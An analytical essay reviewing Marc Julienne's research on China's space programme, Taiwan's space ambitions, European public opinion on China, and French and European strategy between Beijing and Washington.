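Launch costs may now matter more than any of the three. SCSP's *Space Race in the 21st Century*, an American comparison of the United States and China, estimates that putting a kilogram into low orbit costs 857 dollars on SpaceX's partly reusable Falcon 9 and 8,571 dollars on China's expendable Long March 2D. SCSP expects China to master frequent launches with reusable rockets before the end of the decade. Guowang will need that kind of launch capability to meet its later targets.

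Julienne expected these constellations to have both commercial and military uses, and others have since put more emphasis on the military ones. MERICS reports that Starlink's performance in Ukraine led the Chinese military to study low orbit closely. That interest is a good reason to expect military uses. The Space Review notes that Chinese statements mention several missions for Guowang besides internet service, but that very little is known about what the satellites can do.

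### Space services abroad

Julienne has written little about the Digital Silk Road, China's programme of building digital networks in other countries, or about offering Chinese satellite navigation abroad. The closest he comes is a January 2024 chapter on space diplomacy, *China International Space Cooperation Heading South*. He thought China might succeed in working with developing countries and could help build "the space powers of tomorrow". He did not think this would make up for the cooperation China used to have with established space powers, and Russia's political and technological state did not help. He wrote that China might soon have to rely only on itself, as it was used to doing.

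Julienne's argument concerns partners who can contribute technology. It leaves open whether China can find customers, which matters more for satellite internet. Countries with no rocket expertise to share can still buy internet access from China. CSIS's *Strategic Implications of the PRC's Mega-Constellation Initiatives on Southeast Asia* treats Southeast Asia as a priority testing ground for SpaceSail because many people there still lack good connections.

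### The Moon

The search for partners has been most visible in the lunar programme. In *Racing to the Moon*, an October 2023 brief, Julienne and his Ifri colleague Paul Wohrer see only a partial likeness between the contest between China and the United States and the race of the 1960s, because this time both countries want a lasting scientific presence, with crewed stations as the ultimate goal.

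China plans an International Lunar Research Station near the Moon's south pole. It began the project with Russia. According to New Space Economy's *ReConnect China Policy Brief*, an outline of the paper, China has become the main driver since the war in Ukraine made Russia a less reliable and less attractive partner. Both China and the United States still had to develop heavy rockets, crewed spacecraft and landers. Julienne and Wohrer judged that the United States kept a significant lead in technology and diplomacy.

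The diplomatic part of that judgement held up well in the following months. In March 2024 Julienne told SpaceNews, for *China adds new moon base project partners*, that only one country, Egypt, had signed a cooperation agreement on the station with China. The other partners included universities, companies and astronomical associations, which he took as a sign that China lacked better options. The United States had many experienced space powers behind its Artemis Accords, a set of principles for lunar exploration. This qualifies his 2021 view that China was making the most of international space law while Washington seemed to have gone its own way, because many countries joined Washington in working outside the established forums.

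The US technological lead has narrowed as China has tested the landing and take-off of a crewed lunar lander and fired the engines of the Long March 10, the rocket meant to carry its astronauts, for 30 seconds. *After recent tests, China appears likely to beat the United States back to the Moon* draws its conclusion from these trials. The lander and the heavy rocket were among the main hurdles that Julienne and Wohrer had listed. Ground trials are still a long way from a landing, however, and neither country's current programme had put a crew on the Moon by early December 2026.

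China's official date for its first crewed Moon landing is still "before 2030", but the lunar research station is expected later. Ifri's 2021 summary of Julienne's study gave 2030 as the date for a lunar base, while *China as a Space Power*, a German brief published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung in April 2026, gives 2035 for the station's completion.

China in Space's *China Is Not Racing to the Moon* rejects the idea of a race, arguing that Washington has imposed it on a Chinese programme that moves slowly and steadily. Beijing's fixed target date fits that argument. But the remarks of Ye Peijian, the chief designer of the lunar programme, sound a lot like a race, though they are only one engineer's view. He said on state television in 2019 that if China did not go now, others would take over and keep it out. Feng, in *China Space Station First Step in Country's Plans to Colonize Space*,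 reports that Ye also compared the Moon and Mars to islands that China disputes with Japan and the Philippines.

### Taiwan's civilian programme

For his fourth study, *Taiwan's Rising Space Program* (2024), Julienne made three research trips to Taiwan and interviewed officials, engineers and the digital minister, Audrey Tang. He describes a small programme that began to grow quickly in 2020. The space agency's budget almost tripled between 2021 and 2024, to 4.4 billion Taiwan dollars (about 134 million US dollars).

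Taiwan's government has two reasons for spending more. It wants a new industry to follow semiconductors, where Taiwan's advantage may run into physical limits after this decade. It also wants communications that would survive a crisis. Taiwan's internet depends on 14 submarine cables, and an earthquake in 2006 cut eight of them. In February 2023 Chinese ships cut the two cables to the Matsu Islands, in what was officially an accident.

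Julienne rules out Starlink as a backup for Taiwan because of its owner, Elon Musk. Tesla, Musk's car company, has a large factory and an important market in China, and Musk has suggested that Taiwan become a special administrative zone like Hong Kong. In 2023 he acknowledged having prevented a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Julienne also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Vladimir Putin once asked Musk not to activate Starlink over Taiwan, as a favour to Xi Jinping. This doesn't prove that Musk would cut Taiwan off in a war, but it makes relying on Starlink a risk that a government planning for a blockade has good reason to avoid.

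Taiwan's largest telecoms company turned instead to the French-owned Eutelsat OneWeb, which had about 630 satellites, roughly a tenth of Starlink's fleet at the time. The government planned to install 700 terminals by the end of 2024. These might keep ministries and emergency services connected, but they could hardly serve a population of more than 23 million. In the longer term, Taiwan wants its own constellation.

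Julienne's main criticism is of industrial strategy. He warns of a "TSMC syndrome", in which many Taiwanese entrepreneurs hope to repeat the chipmaker's success by supplying the one component that every satellite needs. TSMC made Taiwan indispensable to the electronics industry without making it a major producer of smartphones. Similarly, a company could dominate a niche in satellite parts and still leave Taiwan unable to launch or run its own network. TSMC also makes it harder to build a space industry because its high wages draw engineers away.

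Taiwan's space programme is organised in almost the opposite way to what he found in China. The defence ministry had to hand its satellite research to the civilian space agency, and the armed forces will use civilian satellites and data rather than their own. Officials wanted to avoid provoking Beijing and to reassure foreign partners. Several people told Julienne that the transfer had done little harm, because the military had never been very interested in space.

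## Surveys, country comparisons and commentary: his advice to France and Europe

Julienne has also studied how Europeans see China. In September and October 2020 he worked on a survey of 13 European countries organised from Palacký University in the Czech Republic. He co-wrote the comparative report, *European public opinion on China in the age of COVID-19* by Turcsányi, Šimalčík and colleagues, and was first author on the French report, *French public opinion on China in the age of COVID-19* by Julienne, Turcsányi and colleagues.

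The French sample was 1,530 people aged 18 to 70, who answered online and matched the population by gender, age, education and region. They rated their feelings towards a list of countries from 0 to 100. Sixty-two per cent gave China 45 or less, and only 16 per cent gave it 55 or more. Of the countries listed, only North Korea did worse.

One question dealt directly with technology. Asked which countries France should work with to build its 5G mobile networks, and allowed to choose more than one, 56 per cent of respondents accepted European companies, 38 per cent Japanese ones and 25 per cent Chinese ones, with American and South Korean companies in between. Among respondents' priorities for French policy towards China, cybersecurity came first and promoting trade and investment came last. The low priority given to trade made France unusual among the 13 countries.

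Julienne and colleagues conclude that the French largely agree about China whatever their politics. The best evidence is that 64 per cent of Emmanuel Macron's 2017 voters and 63 per cent of Marine Le Pen's had a negative view of the country. The comparison between parties is weaker. They treat Les Républicains, on the right, as a slight exception because 23 per cent of the party's voters viewed China positively, but the survey included only 90 of the party's voters. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of almost nine points.

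Covid-19 was by far the most common answer when the survey asked what people first thought of on hearing about China, and 28 per cent agreed that a Chinese laboratory had made the virus and that someone had spread it intentionally. Other polls that year were also unfavourable to China. AICGS's *As Europe Readies to Recalibrate Its Relationship with China* (2020) cites one in which 58 per cent of the French called China's growing influence a negative development. Fortune (2020) reported a Pew poll in which majorities in all 14 countries surveyed had a negative view of China. Such views reached a record high in nine of the countries, but not in France.

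The 2020 percentages are a useful baseline but a poor guide to opinion in 2026, after the invasion of Ukraine and Donald Trump's return. Some of the comparisons, such as the preference for Japanese over American companies in 5G, are hard to attribute to the virus. The detailed answers need more caution, since respondents rated the Belt and Road Initiative, or New Silk Roads, poorly although 82 per cent had never heard of it. Some of the answers on 5G may also reflect a general dislike of China rather than a view about network security.

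### How the European network compares countries

Julienne's other comparative work is for the European Think-tank Network on China (ETNC), which Ifri co-founded and now coordinates with MERICS and the Elcano Royal Institute in Madrid. For each report, specialists answer the same questions about their own country. They sign their chapters individually, and the network takes no collective position.

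This method shows differences between governments that a study written in Brussels might miss, but its findings are expert judgements rather than measurements. For the report *From a China strategy to no strategy at all*, editors Bartsch and Wessling (2023) also sent the authors a questionnaire. Authors could skip questions and had some freedom to decide what counted as an "unofficial" China strategy, so the totals are approximate.

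Julienne wrote the French chapter of the 2023 report. According to Ifri's summary, he found France's China policy hard to grasp because no central document set it out. France was protecting its economic interests for as long as it could while pushing for new EU defences against Chinese practices. The policy's vagueness had caused misunderstandings with allies and poor coordination within the French government. France was not unusual, since only six of the 24 countries had published a formal China strategy. Only six had security rules or guidelines for research institutions, and France was not one of them.

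Julienne wrote the French chapter of the network's 2025 report with his colleague John Seaman. Seaman alone wrote the French chapters of the 2024 report, on reducing dependence on China, and the 2026 report, on China as a technology power. Julienne therefore has no chapter in the network's two reports closest to technology policy.

### Europe between two powers in 2025

*Quest for Strategic Autonomy* (Esteban and Otero-Iglesias, June 2025) covers 21 EU member states, the United Kingdom and the EU itself. Each chapter describes a country's relations with Washington and Beijing, how it handles the friction between the two, and whether a change of leaders would alter its policy. Support for "strategic autonomy", meaning less reliance on outside powers for security, technology and the economy, was growing in most of the countries and falling only in Hungary and Italy.

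Governments agreed much less on what to do about particular technologies. Romania, Sweden and Lithuania had banned Chinese suppliers from 5G networks, and Britain had ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment by 2027. Germany had agreed with its operators to remove Huawei and ZTE components by 2029, but it was still among the countries with the most Chinese equipment. Ireland replaced the phrase "high-risk vendor" in a telecoms bill with "relevant vendor" after lobbying by Huawei.

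Export controls were just as uneven. EU law already covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Lithuania, Spain, the Netherlands and Italy had added national lists that go further. France supported stronger controls but was not among them. This patchwork is weak because a buyer refused in one member state can look for a similar product in another. European companies also faced American controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to some EU countries but not others, which made it harder for Europeans to act together.

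In the French chapter, Seaman and Julienne describe a government trying to do several things *en même temps* ("at the same time"), a phrase associated with Macron. Paris limited Huawei's role in 5G but welcomed the company's first European factory, in Alsace. It backed EU duties on Chinese electric cars but also sought Chinese investment in batteries. They attribute this to France's dependence on Chinese supply chains for materials and technology while it builds alternatives, including a rare-earth supply chain that it hoped to complete within three years.

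These policies are more compatible than they look, because a network operator depends on its supplier for years of maintenance and updates, whereas a battery factory on French soil brings jobs and perhaps know-how. But Beijing retaliated against French activism in Brussels with tariffs on cognac and armagnac, which matter little to China but a great deal to French producers.

The chapter's harshest criticism is of Washington. Seaman and Julienne write that the United States was moving away from French and European interests, and that France was not moving closer to Beijing. They list AI safety among the subjects on which Washington had abandoned the international cooperation that Paris valued. In 2023 Julienne had still placed France alongside its American ally, while noting that it was keen to avoid escalation. Two years later he and Seaman thought France might have to limit its dealings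 with the United States as well as with China, moving from "at the same time" to "neither, nor".

They also identify a contradiction in French policy. France wants a sovereign Europe but is reluctant to give the EU more authority over foreign policy and economic security. For example, it opposed an EU role in screening European investment abroad because it considers such screening a national matter. The 2020 survey suggests that French voters may share this reluctance. Respondents generally wanted French foreign policy aligned with the EU's, but on China 35 per cent preferred an independent French strategy, 16 per cent wanted France to lead an EU strategy and 7 per cent wanted it to follow one.

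### His own line on France

Julienne's commentary on Macron became more favourable after 2023. Before Xi Jinping's state visit in May 2024, Julienne wrote about the "stumbling blocks" piling up in a relationship that both governments still described as positive. A week after the visit, in *Macron's China Policy*, he regretted that France had not changed course sooner but thought Macron now understood that good relations with Beijing were not enough without a balance of power. In June, he, Seaman and Céline Pajon wrote that France, which called itself a "balanced power", was adapting to competition with China. The Atlantic Council cites that article to argue that Macron's support for EU measures to strengthen economic and technological resilience had made relations with China more confrontational.

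In May 2025, Julienne contributed to a ChinaFile discussion about how Trump's presidency would change relations between the EU and China. He had already given journalists part of his answer that spring, saying in remarks reproduced by Ifri that he did not "buy this idea of a Chinese charm offensive". He remembered a real one in 2017, when Beijing approached Europe enthusiastically about working together on climate and other issues, and found the new version thin by comparison.

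His fullest comments that year are in Robertson's *Europe Tempted by Closer Relations With China Following Trump's Hostility*. He called electric cars the most important economic and political challenge from China, one that could "kill the European automotive industry" and its roughly 3 million jobs. Still, he wanted more cooperation, provided it was "on an equal footing". China needs the European market because its factories produce more than it can sell at home, and he thought this gave Europe leverage even while its alliance with Washington was in trouble. If Europe negotiated without using that leverage, China would take advantage.

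This view of Europe's position is more confident than the French chapter supports. Access to the European market matters a lot to Beijing, but the EU can only threaten to restrict it if its members agree, and they were far from unanimous when they voted on electric-car tariffs in 2024. China can also choose whom to punish, as it did with French cognac producers.

More recently he has written about potential partners elsewhere in Asia. In November 2025 he argued for opening the G7 to South Korea. In April 2026, when Macron toured Japan and South Korea, Julienne wrote that the interests of France, Japan and South Korea had "never been more aligned" and saw a historic opportunity for Europe and East Asia's democracies. Ifri presents both articles as arguments about diplomacy, without mentioning technology. The 2025 chapter does list AI governance and the digital transformation among the subjects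 on which France hoped to work with Indo-Pacific powers.

### Partnerships, standards and norms

The quantum brief of October 2024 is the main source for Julienne's concrete advice on technology. He wanted careful scrutiny of partnerships with China and of European investment there. He also wanted Europe to keep up in quantum applications and standards, so that it would not rely entirely on technology and norms from "foreign powers", which included the United States as well as China. He thought Europe might also help prevent American and Chinese norms from diverging.

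Standards let equipment from different manufacturers work together. A standard for quantum key distribution might specify how one company's device passes a key to another company's encryption system, or how a laboratory checks that the device leaks nothing. Companies that help write a standard can build on what they already make, while others have to adapt. If China and the United States adopted incompatible standards, a European bank or network operator would have to choose between them or pay for both.

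Scrutinising partnerships can conflict with keeping up in applications. China leads in quantum communication, so a European laboratory that avoids Chinese partners may lose access to some of the best work. The problem extends beyond quantum physics. *Fragmented Europe*, the latest ETNC report, edited by Bartsch and Wessling (2026), cites an Australian tracker that has China leading research in 66 of 74 technologies. It also reports that many German scientists and companies see not collaborating as a risk in itself, while security officials worry more about unwanted technology transfer.

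The Hefei laboratories can be used to argue for both caution and cooperation. They benefited from European training, which shows how much a country can gain from another's openness, and Europeans might now gain in the same way. Julienne's advice allows for this, because he calls for scrutiny rather than a ban. But somebody has to judge each project, including its military uses and what each partner would learn, and in 2023 France did not even have guidelines for its research institutions. The EU has since taken a blunter approach, excluding Chinese entities from large parts of its Horizon Europe research programme, as Arcesati (2026) notes in *EU*, the chapter on the Union in the same report.

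Keeping up also supports the third aim up to a point, since a country with no quantum industry has little influence when engineers negotiate a standard. But if Europe wrote separate rules to protect its independence, the world could end up with three sets of rules instead of two. The aims are compatible only if Europeans take their technology into international bodies that include Chinese and American engineers. A mediator also needs access to both sides. A European government that copied every American restriction on Chinese quantum laboratories would have little to offer Beijing, and one that ignored them all might lose access to American components. Julienne seems right to be cautious in writing only that Europe "may" play this role.

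### The case for Beijing and the case for Washington

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, argued for closer ties between Europe and China. 9DASHLINE's *Impasse* quotes him calling the two "partners, not rivals" and sets out the Chinese view that closer ties would help Europe's economy, secure the means for its green transition and free it from an unreliable American patron. According to an article on China-US Focus, cooperation on climate and AI regulation is "inevitable" because Trump has stepped back from both.

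The argument is strongest on green technology, where Europe can hardly meet its climate targets without Chinese products. It is weaker on AI, because an American withdrawal leaves a gap but does not bring European and Chinese ideas about regulation any closer. Seaman found the two sides' priorities diverging when he studied AI standards. Julienne objects more generally that Trump's hostility has not removed the old disputes over subsidies, market access and human rights. He points to the investment agreement that Brussels and Beijing reached in 2020 after seven years of talks, which the European Parliament then froze over political differences.

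Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, said in January 2025 that Russia could not wage war in Europe without the support of partners including China, according to the Estonian chapter in Esteban and Otero-Iglesias. For a small country on Russia's border, American protection matters more than a trade dispute. In Kayali's *It's not just TikTok*, Ifri's Mathilde Velliet summarised a related argument from Washington that, because the United States is a democracy and an ally, Europeans should not put it on the same footing as China.

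That argument is persuasive on defence, where no European government could turn to Beijing instead. It is weaker as a case for depending on American technology, since Washington did not exempt every EU country from its controls on AI chips, despite being an ally. Europe has also had to concede more to stay aligned with Washington. The Jacques Delors Institute (2026) calls the EU's concessions in the recent Turnberry trade agreement "humiliating". EUISS (2025), the EU's security institute, recommends that Europe follow its own interests on China rather than try to please Trump, while working with the Americans in sectors where both sides benefit. Julienne's position is similar.

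French policy has been moving the same way. In the 2026 ETNC chapter, which Ifri's *Fragmented Europe* (2026) summarises, Seaman writes that France wants its own capacity in AI and quantum applications, and that this limits its engagement with both powers. In green technology, Paris increasingly wants Chinese investors to hand over know-how in return for access. This demand will test the leverage Julienne believes Europe has. Seaman doubts Beijing will agree, because it has recently tightened control over Chinese investment abroad.
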